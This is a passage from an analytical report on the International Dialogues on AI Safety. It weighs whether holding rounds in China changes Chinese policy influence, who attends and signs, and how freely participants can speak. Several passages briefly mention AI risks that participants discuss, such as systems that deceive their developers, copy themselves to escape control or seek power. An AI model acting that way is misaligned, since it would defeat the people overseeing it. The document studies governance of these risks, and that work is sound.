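IDAIS has a modest part in the fuller history by Singer and colleagues, which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They trace the association mainly to the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the British and American safety institutes announced there. They mention the Ditchley Park statement as one of several signs that Chinese experts were worried, and do not credit the Beijing round with any particular effect. In their view, including prominent Chinese figures in foreign forums helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject at home. They say the government probably backed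 the association more to gain a place in global discussions than out of fear of catastrophe.

On this account, ideas can reach the Chinese government wherever a meeting takes place, because academics in China are often the main channel for policy ideas. Xue advises the State Council, the country's cabinet, and Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Either can take a proposal home from Venice or London. A Chinese venue also lets foreign scientists make the case to officials in person, which may impress them more than a memo from a colleague.

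The evidence from Chinese safety frameworks is more ambiguous. At WAIC in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, with red lines and early-warning indicators for each kind of risk. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. The framework's categories include cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and AI research without human control, all of which have counterparts in the Beijing red lines of March 2024. It also covers persuasion and collusion between systems. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement.

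The laboratory was a local partner of the Shanghai round, but the framework came out within days of it, so most of the text must have been written before the scientists met. The earlier rounds could have influenced it, but so could the similar frameworks that Western AI companies had published, and Concordia AI itself draws that comparison. Whatever influenced it, the framework is a voluntary laboratory document that the government does not enforce.

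Company pledges follow a similar pattern. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for action. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined the following February. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months before Seoul, and 01.AI's founder was among the company heads who met the scientists in Beijing. These ties at two of the three companies suggest a link, but executives who already worried about AI would have been more likely both to meet the scientists and to sign the pledge. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance is not among the three.

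Seventeen companies signed a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024, and the number had grown to 22 by July 2025. The revised version added a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which promotes the commitments, signed the IDAIS statement in July 2025. Concordia AI found the companies' disclosures fairly generic, and the commitments do not define the frontier risks that companies are supposed to prevent.

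In July 2024, four months after the Beijing round, the Party leadership set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety. This looks like weaker evidence of the round's influence than the timing suggests, because the official explanation concerned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which were not in the scientists' red lines.

### Xi Jinping on loss of control

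The most prominent case came on 17 July 2026, when Xi Jinping gave the opening address at WAIC and called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This translation is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies considers this his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. He had used the term in January at a Politburo session about future technologies in general.

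Arcesati is not sure that Xi meant the same thing by "control" as the scientists do. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech leaned towards a broad idea of preserving human judgement and power, while the scientists worry about a system that deceives its developers or copies itself to escape them. But she also notes that Xi distinguished between risks inherent in AI and secondary ones, which could reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves.

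Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributes the change to China's progress. She says officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she argues, the leadership needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their worries. She mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed in 2025. The Call has a thin connection to IDAIS. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, many of the signatories, including Zhang Ya-Qin and Huang Tiejun of BAAI, had signed an earlier statement in 2024, and the article's description of it fits the Beijing statement. But Lu presents the Call as an example of opinion abroad, and none of the five specialists mentions IDAIS.

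The idea also predates the IDAIS series. In July 2023, three months before the meeting at Ditchley Park, China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that the world must prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to press a stop button. In 2021, a committee chaired by Xue had published official ethical norms that asked for AI to stay under human control. Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely follows the summary of the Politburo's session in April 2025. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo for that session, told WAIC three months later that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He had not signed any of the four IDAIS statements issued by then.

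Timing alone is weak evidence that the Chinese rounds influenced officials, because a similar official warning also followed the London round. In April 2026, the scientists in London warned that AI-enabled attacks could shut down hospitals, power grids and financial markets. Three months later, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the official summary of the Shanghai conference, warned of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport and urged leading companies to put guardrails on their models. Chinese officials had other reasons to raise these threats, since Washington and Beijing were by then taking cybersecurity measures against each other's models. Xi's speech came a year after the Shanghai round, and that timing is also weak evidence of influence.

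### What the host gains

Hosts can also gain recognition. A laureate who comes to Shanghai to warn about AI adds to the city's prestige, and its leaders can benefit from that without acting on his warning. The English account of Chen's meeting, in which foreign experts praise the local industry, reads like an example. China Daily (2025) boasts that more than 6,550 scientists, executives, officials and others, including Elon Musk, have appeared on stage at WAIC over seven years.

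The government was promoting a global organisation for cooperation on AI, which Li Qiang proposed in his 2025 speech at WAIC, with Shanghai as its probable headquarters. In July 2026, countries signed the agreement to set it up. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, describes it in the DigiChina forum as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. IDAIS has no role in it, but a city that wants to house such an organisation benefits from a record of hosting eminent foreigners to discuss AI governance.

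The participants do not seem to have answered this objection directly. Bengio's comment after the Beijing round, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, implies one reply. He said that the leading AI countries must collaborate to avoid catastrophe, and on that view some prestige for the host is worth accepting. This argument supports talking to Chinese scientists, which he also did in Venice, more than it supports doing so in China. Yao treats the prestige as an advantage. He told Yicai that Shanghai's strengths could attract overseas experts and make it one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety, so he sees the city's ambitions and the scientists' cause as compatible.

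A better defence of meeting in China is that some of the prestige may go to Chinese scientists who worry about AI, as well as to the state. Their view is a minority one in Chinese policy circles, which care mostly about growth. Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA gives such people a platform that legitimises their concern, and a visit from Hinton could do the same for Yao. European hosts gain from the meetings too, and the Berggruen Institute's magazine celebrated the Venice round, but unlike the Chinese state, these hosts do not govern the country whose laboratories the scientists want to restrain.

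Recognition in Beijing may also hurt a dialogue's standing in Washington. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in working with CnAISDA in 2025 and cite proposed legislation to restrict research with China. By then the US Commerce Department had put BAAI, the local partner of the Beijing round, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. A round with the same host today would probably still attract Chinese officials, but it would be harder to present to American officials as a private meeting of scientists.

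## Who attends in each place

More people from mainland China take part when a round is in China. The second premise is the stronger claim that some of them would not have joined a round in Europe. The best evidence is the IDAIS lists of signatories, which include the posts of nearly everyone who signed the first four statements. They suggest that the Chinese academics sign wherever the meeting is, while the company heads sign mostly in China.

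### Counting the signatories

The count below treats signatories as based in mainland China if their main listed post is there, whatever their nationality. It therefore excludes Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, and includes Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing. Fu Ying's entry lists no post, so she counts under Tsinghua, where she directs CISS.

Company leaders are founders, chairs, chief executives and heads of research whose main post is at a business. State bodies are ministries, agencies and the research institutes under them. This category excludes public universities and laboratories, which would otherwise bring in most of the Chinese participants. Former officials are people who once held senior public office. Their count is a minimum because the lists rarely mention past jobs. A person with two posts can appear in two rows.

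| Group | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Based in mainland China | 4 (21%) | 13 (54%) | 11 (35%) | 15 (47%) |
| Tsinghua University | 2 (11%) | 4 (17%) | 5 (16%) | 6 (19%) |
| BAAI | 1 (5%) | 3 (13%) | 2 (6%) | 0 |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute or Shanghai AI Laboratory | 1 (5%) | 1 (4%) | 4 (13%) | 5 (16%) |
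| Chinese company leaders | 0 | 4 (17%) | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) |
| Chinese state bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (6%) |
| Former officials | 1 (5%) | 1 (4%) | 3 (10%) | 1 (3%) |
| Staff of Western AI companies | 0 | 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

London is not in the table because Tsinghua University and Tsinghua AIR name only the series' four founders in the text of their reports. Two of them work in Beijing, but nobody can estimate a share from the founders alone.

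The Oxford figures are the most reliable, because the original press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and a footnote in the ITU report both give the same 19 names as the IDAIS list. IDAIS has since updated some affiliations. For example, it lists Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, at Johns Hopkins University in 2023, while the press release listed her at the University of Toronto. None of the updates changes who is listed as based in mainland China.

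The Venice count of mainland signatories is probably one too low. The list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, although he was one of the meeting's conveners and appears in photographs of it, and FAR.AI's announcement quotes him praising the statements. It would be odd for him to then refuse to sign them, so the omission looks like a clerical error. Including him, Venice had 12 mainland signatories out of 32, or 38 percent.

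The shares also depend on how many signatories worked outside mainland China. There were only 11 in Beijing, compared with 15 at Ditchley Park, 20 in Venice and 17 in Shanghai. Some of them were the organisers' own staff, including four people from SAIF and one from FAR.AI in Venice, which lowers the mainland share there. Without SAIF and FAR.AI staff, and with Zhang restored, the mainland share is 24 percent at Ditchley Park, 59 percent in Beijing, 44 percent in Venice and 54 percent in Shanghai.

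The Chinese share is therefore higher at both rounds held in China on either measure, but the numbers are small. Shanghai had three more mainland signatories than Venice, and Beijing had one more. A significance test would not help, because SAIF chose the guests rather than sampling them at random.

### Signing without attending, and attending without signing

A signature shows that someone agreed with the text. It does not show that they were in the room.

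Geoffrey Hinton, the most famous Western signatory of the March 2024 Beijing statement, probably did not attend the Beijing meeting in person. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists him as an attendee, but Concordia AI believes he first visited China in July 2025. Both accounts can be right if he joined by video or approved the text from home. Concordia AI could also be mistaken about which visit was his first, though a photograph from the Shanghai Municipal Government confirms the 2025 visit. His signature is therefore not evidence that Western scientists will travel to China.

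Yoshua Bengio may be a similar case in Shanghai. He signed that statement, but IDAIS does not name him among the prominent attendees, who include Hinton, Yao and Russell. The organisers would be unlikely to leave out a founder with a Turing Award if he had come. This is only an inference from the omission of his name, and he may have attended part of the meeting.

Three Chinese signatories, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined the Venice round remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The article is a repost from the Chinese account of SAIF, an organiser of the round. FAR.AI's English announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists Xue as a participant but does not mention that he joined remotely.

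Twelve people from mainland China seem to have signed the Venice statement, but at most nine of them travelled there. Fu Ying signed without travelling, which shows that she could take part in a European round but is weaker evidence of official approval than a trip would have been. For Shanghai, IDAIS lists both her and Xue among the experts who joined the scientists, and does not mention a video link.

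The Chinese account does not explain why the three were absent. Zeng had signed at Ditchley Park the year before, and Fu Ying spoke in Munich in early 2026, so a standing ban on foreign travel is unlikely. They may have had other commitments that week. Whatever the reason, the more politically prominent Chinese participants could attend in Shanghai with less effort than in Venice.

How much it matters that some people attend by video depends on the purpose of the meeting. They can correct a draft and sign it, but they miss the meals and walks where participants say things they would not say to the whole group.

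Some people attended without signing. Tsinghua AIR writes that more than 20 experts came to Ditchley Park and that "some" of them signed. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is listed as attending the Shanghai round but not as signing. Two of his researchers did sign, so the laboratory apparently had no objection to the text. As head of a state-backed laboratory, Zhou may be more careful than his staff about putting his name to demands on governments, or IDAIS may have left him out by mistake, as it seems to have done with Zhang in Venice. Signatures could therefore understate what a Chinese venue achieves if it attracts senior people who will listen and talk but not sign, as Kai-Fu Lee did when he met the scientists in Beijing.

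### People who signed only in China

The Beijing and Venice rounds are the best pair to compare because they were only six months apart and had closely linked themes. Eight of the 13 mainland signatories in Beijing also signed in Venice, if Zhang is included.

The other five were Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, and all four company leaders: the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance, the chief executive of the AI security company RealAI and the chairman of the software group AsiaInfo. The only Chinese company leader who signed in Venice was Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. Zhipu took part in both rounds, but its chief executive signed at the one in the city where he works.

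This could be a matter of convenience. For the head of a Beijing company, a meeting at a Beijing hotel takes a day or two. The Venice meeting took three days and two long flights, and few chief executives would give up most of a week to discuss red lines. Convenience is enough to support the premise that meeting in China brings people who would not otherwise come, whether or not the government stopped them from going abroad.

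The four lists name 25 signatories from mainland China. Thirteen signed only in China, including five of the six company leaders and both signatories from a state body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The other 12 signed at least one European statement, and nearly all of them work at universities or research institutes.

However, eight of the 13 first signed in Shanghai and have had only one European round since then. If several of them signed in London, much of this pattern would disappear.

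Nobody outside SAIF knows whom it invited to Venice. If it invited the four company leaders and they declined, the Beijing venue did bring in people who would not travel. If it invited only scientists and policy experts, the leaders were absent because they weren't invited. SAIF could help settle this without naming anyone by publishing how many people it invited from each country to each round and how many declined.

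Foreign participation changed in a similar way. Of the 20 Venice signatories who worked outside mainland China, 13 also signed in Shanghai, among them Russell, Hadfield and Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic. Most of the other seven came from policy rather than computer science, including Mary Robinson, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ong Chen Hui and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European technical standards for AI. European hosting seems to attract Western policy figures, much as Chinese hosting attracts Chinese company heads. Moving a round to China may therefore bring in more company heads and fewer Western policy figures, while the scientists stay much the same.

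Attendance also differed between Beijing and Shanghai. All 13 mainland signatories at the Beijing meeting had a post in that city, and only Yao also had one in Shanghai. At the Shanghai meeting, eight of the 15 had a post in Shanghai. Several Beijing regulars did not sign there, including Zeng Yi, Wang Zhongyuan, Zhang Hongjiang and Yang Yaodong, an alignment researcher at Peking University. All four had signed in Venice, so a meeting in China was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to take part. BAAI went from three signatories in Beijing to two in Venice and none in Shanghai.

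SAIF may have been wary of inviting BAAI staff to Shanghai because BAAI is on the US Entity List, though the list does not bar anyone from attending a seminar. It is just as likely that local partners in Shanghai filled the places with people they knew.

### Visas, approvals and warnings

Chinese citizens need a visa to enter Britain or Italy, and staff of public universities and state research institutes generally need their employer's permission for work trips abroad. A refusal of either could keep someone away without being made public. The organisers do not report any refusals, but they would have little reason to.

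At the end of February 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away confidential information, or that the United States would detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The newspaper's unnamed sources said there was no outright ban, but that authorities also discouraged non-urgent travel to American allies. Those who went were expected to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Having to report back could also affect what people say while abroad.

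These warnings could affect a meeting in Britain or Italy, since both are American allies. But the report came nearly six months after the Venice round, so the warnings do not explain why the company leaders were missing there, unless officials were already giving the same advice privately.

It is more relevant to London. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went in April 2026 despite the warnings, but they are eminent professors and founders of the series, so their trip is weak evidence of whether the head of a company developing advanced models could go. If the warnings are still in force, they most affect the group that has so far signed mainly in China. That would be a better argument for Chinese hosting now than it was in 2024.

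Travel to mainland China has obstacles too. At the time of the Beijing round, the US State Department advised Americans to reconsider going there, citing exit bans and the arbitrary enforcement of local laws. In November 2024 it softened this to a recommendation to exercise increased caution. The Shanghai round took place under the milder advice, and the number of signatories from outside mainland China rose from 11 in Beijing to 17. The change in advice can't be credited with much of this increase, because Shanghai also had Hinton and the World AI Conference to attract people.

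Such advice does not bind people outside government, but their employers' rules can. A company with valuable models has good reason to worry about the laptops and phones its staff take to China. Western AI companies seldom publish these rules. Bowman's signature in Shanghai shows at most that Anthropic did not stop him from signing, which he could have done from California. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also signed there. He advised the American companies xAI and Scale AI but was not their employee.

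No employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four statements. Since two of those rounds took place in Europe, rules about visiting China cannot be the whole explanation. Company lawyers might also object to what the statements say. The Ditchley Park signatories, for instance, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

### Growth and invitations as rival explanations

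The series became better known over time, which may explain more of the Chinese participation than the venue does. Four people from mainland China signed at Ditchley Park and about 12 signed in Venice less than a year later, though both rounds were in Europe. Beijing had one more mainland signatory than Venice, and Shanghai had three more.

Growth alone does not explain why company leaders attended in Beijing but were mostly absent in Venice. It does make the first European meeting, at Ditchley Park, a poor baseline. Chinese participation more than tripled between Ditchley Park and Beijing, but much of that increase lasted after the series moved back to Europe, so comparing only those two meetings overstates the effect of moving to China.

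The Beijing round may have caused part of that growth. Of the 12 mainland signatories in Venice, four had first signed at Ditchley Park, four (Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wang Zhongyuan and Yang Yaodong) had first signed in Beijing, and four were new. If the Beijing four joined because the second round was held nearby, meeting in China helped the series recruit people who later took part in Venice. Two of them took part in Venice remotely, and SAIF might have recruited them by other means, for example through Yao and Zhang, who work at the same university as Fu and Xue.

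The local partners brought some of their own people, but too few to fully explain the mainland share. BAAI had three signatories in Beijing, one of whom, Zhang Hongjiang, had already signed in England. The two local partners in Shanghai had five, three of whom had already signed in Venice. Without the two first-time signatories from the partners' staff in each city, the mainland share is still 50 percent in Beijing and 43 percent in Shanghai.

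Partners can also suggest guests from outside their own institutions, and this influence is much harder to trace. Two professors from Fudan University and a co-founder of StepFun, a Shanghai AI company, signed for the first time in Shanghai. Any of them could have come through a local contact, SAIF or an earlier signatory. The World AI Conference may also have affected who attended. The two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology work in Beijing, but their academy probably had business at the conference anyway.

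Chinese laboratories and Western companies can meet outside both China and Europe, as they did in Singapore in April 2025 at the first scientific exchange on AI safety. The participant list on SCAI (2025), the website of a Singaporean government conference on AI, has 111 entries. They include Lu Chaochao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai, and Wang Jingyu of Tsinghua. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and his colleague Adam Kalai are also listed. The meeting took place two months after the reported travel warnings, which concerned the United States and its allies and so did not clearly cover Singapore.

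The comparison has the same weakness as the Shanghai round. A large machine-learning conference, ICLR, was in Singapore that week, so many of these researchers would have been in the city already. Participants also discussed research priorities rather than drafting demands on governments. An OpenAI employee may find it easier to discuss how to test a model than to sign a call for mandatory limits on it.

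## What can be said in the room

Openness means the range of subjects that people can raise, and it can differ between a meeting's agenda, its closed discussions and its published statement. A Chinese host might accept a session on AI systems escaping human control, while participants avoid saying which laboratory's model has come closest. Participants might also discuss that laboratory freely and then leave it out of the statement they sign. Anyone can read the statement, and outsiders usually learn the agenda in outline, but it is much harder to find out what people say in the closed discussions. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as the rules that give people a reason to be careful and the little that participants say afterwards.

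### Approval for an international conference

Either the Education Ministry or the State Council must approve each international conference a Chinese university holds, under *在华举办国际会议管理办法的实施细则*, a set of implementing rules based on Education Ministry documents. The State Council decides on meetings that concern China's core interests, major sensitive issues or important international questions. It also decides on very large meetings and on those with a foreign minister, a former head of state or a Chinese leader among the guests. In science and technology, "very large" means at least 300 foreign guests or 800 people in all.

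The IDAIS rounds are far smaller, and both Chinese rounds had fewer than 20 signatories from outside mainland China. A science meeting with fewer than 30 foreign guests can skip the annual planning process if it avoids sensitive political issues, though it still needs approval. The guest list could matter more than the size. If a Chinese university had hosted the Venice round under these rules, the application would have gone to the State Council because Mary Robinson, a former president, attended.

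The subject can also slow an application down. If a meeting of any size touches on sensitive or ideological issues, the Education Ministry must first ask the Foreign Ministry or another ministry for a written opinion. The same applies if the organisers invite foreign journalists or "sensitive" people, including members of American and European legislatures.

Tsinghua University's *国际会议正式报批管理*, its guide to getting a conference approved, requires organisers to submit the theme, a list of topics, a timetable and the names and employers of everyone attending. They must state whether the meeting involves secrets or sensitive issues and, if so, explain how. If a foreign organisation is taking part, they must describe it and report how it refers to Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The application must reach the higher authorities at least three months before the organisers announce the meeting, or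 four months if it concerns sensitive issues. After approval they cannot, in principle, change the theme, size, date or place.

This procedure makes late additions difficult. Suppose a company released a model with alarming new abilities two weeks before a meeting. The organisers could discuss it only if it fitted a heading that the university had already submitted. A broad heading such as "frontier AI risks" would cover many such developments.

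Organisers at Tsinghua also sign a confidentiality pledge that covers the discussion itself. They promise to keep state secrets and the university's internal business out of the meeting, and to vet the papers and participants. They also promise to keep track of what delegates say and to report any leak or sensitive content promptly to the university's secrecy and international offices. This last promise follows a requirement for meetings with sensitive content, so it may apply only to those.

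Other universities have similar rules. Under rules revised in May 2026, the Party's propaganda department at Shanghai University of Engineering Science reviews the theme and content of each conference. Departments must check papers for political errors, and speakers who refuse to correct one cannot present. Peking University's *北京大学关于在华举办国际学术会议的规定* (2022) requires hosts to find out beforehand what participants will discuss. Staff at the university's School of International Studies are not supposed to invite foreign officials, former officials or military personnel without special approval, according to *国关学院关于举办涉外会议的申报、审批流程* (2019), which would complicate a Track 1.5 meeting because such meetings include officials.

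None of these rules defines a sensitive issue, though Taiwan is the usual example. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *上海交通大学医学院举办国际会议管理办法* bans any suggestion of "two Chinas" along with unspecified "other sensitive issues". The rules don't give AI risk as an example, and a host could reasonably present it as a technical subject. But a cautious host can avoid months of consultation by leaving out a doubtful topic, and nobody outside the institution will know it was considered. This caution is a better reason to expect narrower agendas in China than any list of forbidden subjects.

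These rules apply to universities, but none of the three local partners at the two Chinese rounds was a university. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* classifies them all as state-backed laboratories. They presumably had to follow a comparable procedure, but it may have been lighter or stricter, and nobody has published their applications.

### The NGO law and Shanghai's two partners

As an American charity, the Safe AI Forum also has to consider China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which came into force in January 2017. Under Article 9, as given in ChinaFile's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities*, a foreign NGO must either register an office in mainland China or file documents for each temporary activity. Otherwise, it may not operate there or pay anyone else to do so.

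A foreign NGO without an office in China needs a Chinese partner. Under Article 16, as translated in China Development Brief's *English Translation of China’s New Law on Overseas NGOs*, the partner can be a state authority, mass organisation, public institution or social organisation. Private companies are not on the list, so an AI start-up could not be the partner. The partner must file at least 15 days before the activity begins, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026). Filing is a way of informing the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, according to the *FAQ* from ICNL, a non-profit that studies civil society law.

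The Shanghai round shows how little outsiders can learn about this process. Its two local partners are state-backed, so either might have qualified to file, but there is no public account of whether one did. The place to check would be the table of filings since 2017 linked from ChinaFile's *What Is Considered a Temporary Activity*. Finding no filing there would prove little, because Article 53 of the law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese research bodies in the natural sciences and engineering to other regulations, and the organisers may have regarded the round as one of those exchanges.

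Organisers need a Chinese partner, which gives Chinese institutions some influence over the agenda because they can decline to take part. There is no report that either Shanghai partner asked SAIF to drop a subject, and both had reasons to want a frank discussion. Yao heads one of them, and the other was about to publish its own framework on severe AI risks. An organiser whose partner had no interest in AI safety might have a very different experience.

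Article 5 of the law also bars foreign NGOs from engaging in or funding political activities, which it does not define. The authorities evidently did not object to the scientists' recommendations to governments. They might have reacted differently to a text that criticised Chinese regulators.

### Espionage and state secrets

Two other laws affect what people can safely say in a meeting. China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, effective that July, before the first IDAIS round. The law had protected state secrets and intelligence, and the revision added other documents, data, materials and items that concern national security and interests, without defining those interests.

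The revised State Secrets Law took effect on 1 May 2024, between the Beijing and Shanghai rounds. Scientific and technological secrets already counted as state secrets. The revision added a duty to protect "work secrets", which are matters a state body handles that are not state secrets but could do some harm if they became known.

A scientist faces little risk under either law when discussing published research or a hypothetical escape by an AI system. The risk comes from discussing specifics, such as unpublished test results for a Chinese model, what an official said in a private briefing, or what a laboratory would do if it lost control of a system. People preparing for a crisis would find these details most useful. A foreign guest may also hesitate to ask for them, because a request for unpublished data about a state-backed laboratory could look like intelligence gathering.

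The laws may therefore make the discussion less specific without changing the agenda. Nobody seems to have faced an investigation over an AI safety dialogue, but a law can make people cautious without anyone enforcing it against them.

### Limits in Britain and Italy

A private group in Britain or Italy can hold a closed meeting without submitting its agenda to the government or having a local partner notify the police. The main legal limits there concern technology and secrets. British export controls cover the transfer of listed technology abroad, and Italy applies the European Union's rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Both exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

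American participants are subject to American export rules wherever they meet, whether in Shanghai or Venice. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology can count as an export, even in conversation, although published information and fundamental research are exempt. Discussing whether a model deceives its testers would rarely cause trouble, but an engineer who explained how to make the chips that trained it could break the law.

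Britain also has a newer espionage law, the National Security Act 2023, which makes it an offence to disclose protected information or trade secrets in certain circumstances that involve a foreign power. The main offences came into force in December 2023, between the Ditchley Park and London meetings. They are narrower than the Chinese provisions, because the prosecution must prove a link to a foreign power and, for trade secrets, that the information has commercial value and its owner protects it. Still, a Chinese professor invited to London to discuss unreleased models might want legal advice as well.

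Company secrecy applies in every country. Employees of AI developers normally sign confidentiality agreements, and a developer would want to keep an unreleased model's weaknesses from competitors. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions may stop their staff from attending if they fear technical know-how will reach a rival. They suggest that organisers ban the sharing of technical specifics, invite people likely to respect the ban and keep to conceptual questions. Following this advice would narrow the discussion wherever the meeting was held.

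The guide also suggests avoiding military applications of AI, since national security tends to make people think in terms of winners and losers. Facilitators might also ask participants to set aside wider US-China disagreements, though the guide describes this as a difficult trade-off. SAIF's Fynn Heide helped write this advice, so any avoidance of military AI in Shanghai could come from the organisers' own preference as easily as from Chinese pressure. Chinese experts will discuss the subject in a series set up for it, as the Brookings talks with CISS show.

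### Surveys of self-censorship

The best-known figures come from *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), for which Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 people who study China. Roughly 9 percent said that the authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, in the previous ten years. Among those who worked in archives, 26 percent had been refused access, and 5 percent of researchers reported some difficulty getting a visa. About 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field.

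The gap between the first and last figures matters most for a dialogue. Far more scholars worried about self-censorship than had ever faced questioning, so a few cases may be enough to make a whole profession careful. But the 70 percent agreed only that self-censorship is a problem in the field, which does not mean they had all censored themselves.

The survey's findings apply only partly to AI scientists. China scholars often study subjects that the state finds threatening, and a scholar who cannot get a visa may lose access for the rest of a career. Geoffrey Hinton could continue his work if China never admitted him again. A young researcher who hopes to collaborate with a Chinese laboratory has more to lose, as does SAIF, which needs visas and local partners for any future round in China. The survey also predates the 2023 and 2024 laws, and its respondents were mostly foreigners, so we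 can learn almost nothing from it about how Chinese scientists speak at such meetings.

In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in an online survey of Chinese citizens. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it, without any individual revealing their opinion. Measured support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when the researchers asked directly than when they used lists.

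Many Chinese respondents gave safer answers on political questions even in an online survey. This does not show that they would do the same on AI risk, because the premier himself says that humans must keep control of AI, so agreeing is no test of loyalty. The result is more relevant to questions such as whether the Chinese government would report an accident at one of its own laboratories. A scientist who doubted that it would report one would have good reason to keep quiet.

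### On the record in Shanghai

Public statements are a useful baseline for judging what people avoid in private. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing round, Concordia AI held a forum on AI safety at the World AI Conference. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks, and the organisers put the speeches online. Concordia AI (2024) reports that Zhang Ya-Qin spoke about loss of control and existential risk. Yang Yaodong worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, called for ways to detect AI agents that start to seek power.

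At the Shanghai forum, Xue Lan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also discussed the official talks held in Geneva two months earlier, and both acknowledged that the American and Chinese sides may have come with different expectations. This was mild, but Xue, an adviser to China's cabinet, was willing to discuss the shortcomings of an official dialogue in public, in China, with an American.

A year later, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned the conference that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, according to Concordia AI. Eric Schmidt proposed red lines and measures against proliferation in a conversation with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive.

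If people can raise these subjects on a public stage in Shanghai, a host has little reason to keep them out of a closed room there. That rules out any version of the third premise in which the extreme risks themselves are taboo. In the public accounts, speakers criticised current safety methods at length, but Concordia AI's summaries record no criticism of how the Chinese government supervises its own developers. Foreign speakers may simply have been polite to their hosts, and they said little against Washington either.

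A topic can have official approval and still attract little interest. Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control over AI at the 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC), but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) concluded that proposals built around loss of control were unlikely to gain traction. It suggested that cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks might do better.

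The Shanghai round covered the topic that Asia Society considered harder to promote in China, while the London round covered the easier ones, which suggests that location does not decide the subject.

### Accounts from closed meetings

Participants in the five rounds seem to have published almost nothing about how frankly people spoke. The available material is mostly expectation or official courtesy. In their guide, Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties than American ones, which might limit what they could say and change how others interpreted their words. They compared this to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet scientists were closer to their government than Americans were to theirs. They linked the limit to participants' institutions, and recommended a relatively neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

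Hosts' reports are even less useful. Fudan University wrote that a workshop it held with SAIF helped lay the groundwork for "deeper mutual understanding and cooperation among scholars", but a university would write much the same about a meeting where everyone read out prepared remarks.

Asia Society reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories said they faced no government pressure to stop releasing their models openly. They were at least willing to talk about their relations with the government, but "no pressure" is the easiest answer to give in Shanghai, whether or not it is true, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an account of pressure would have been.

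SAIF could easily collect better evidence by asking everyone after each round to write on an unsigned slip whether they had held back from raising something, and whether the venue was a reason. Organisers would learn more from these slips than from any official readout, provided that participants trusted whoever collected them. A list experiment would not work with about 30 people, because the difference between two groups of 15 would be mostly noise.

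### The crisis workshop in Shanghai

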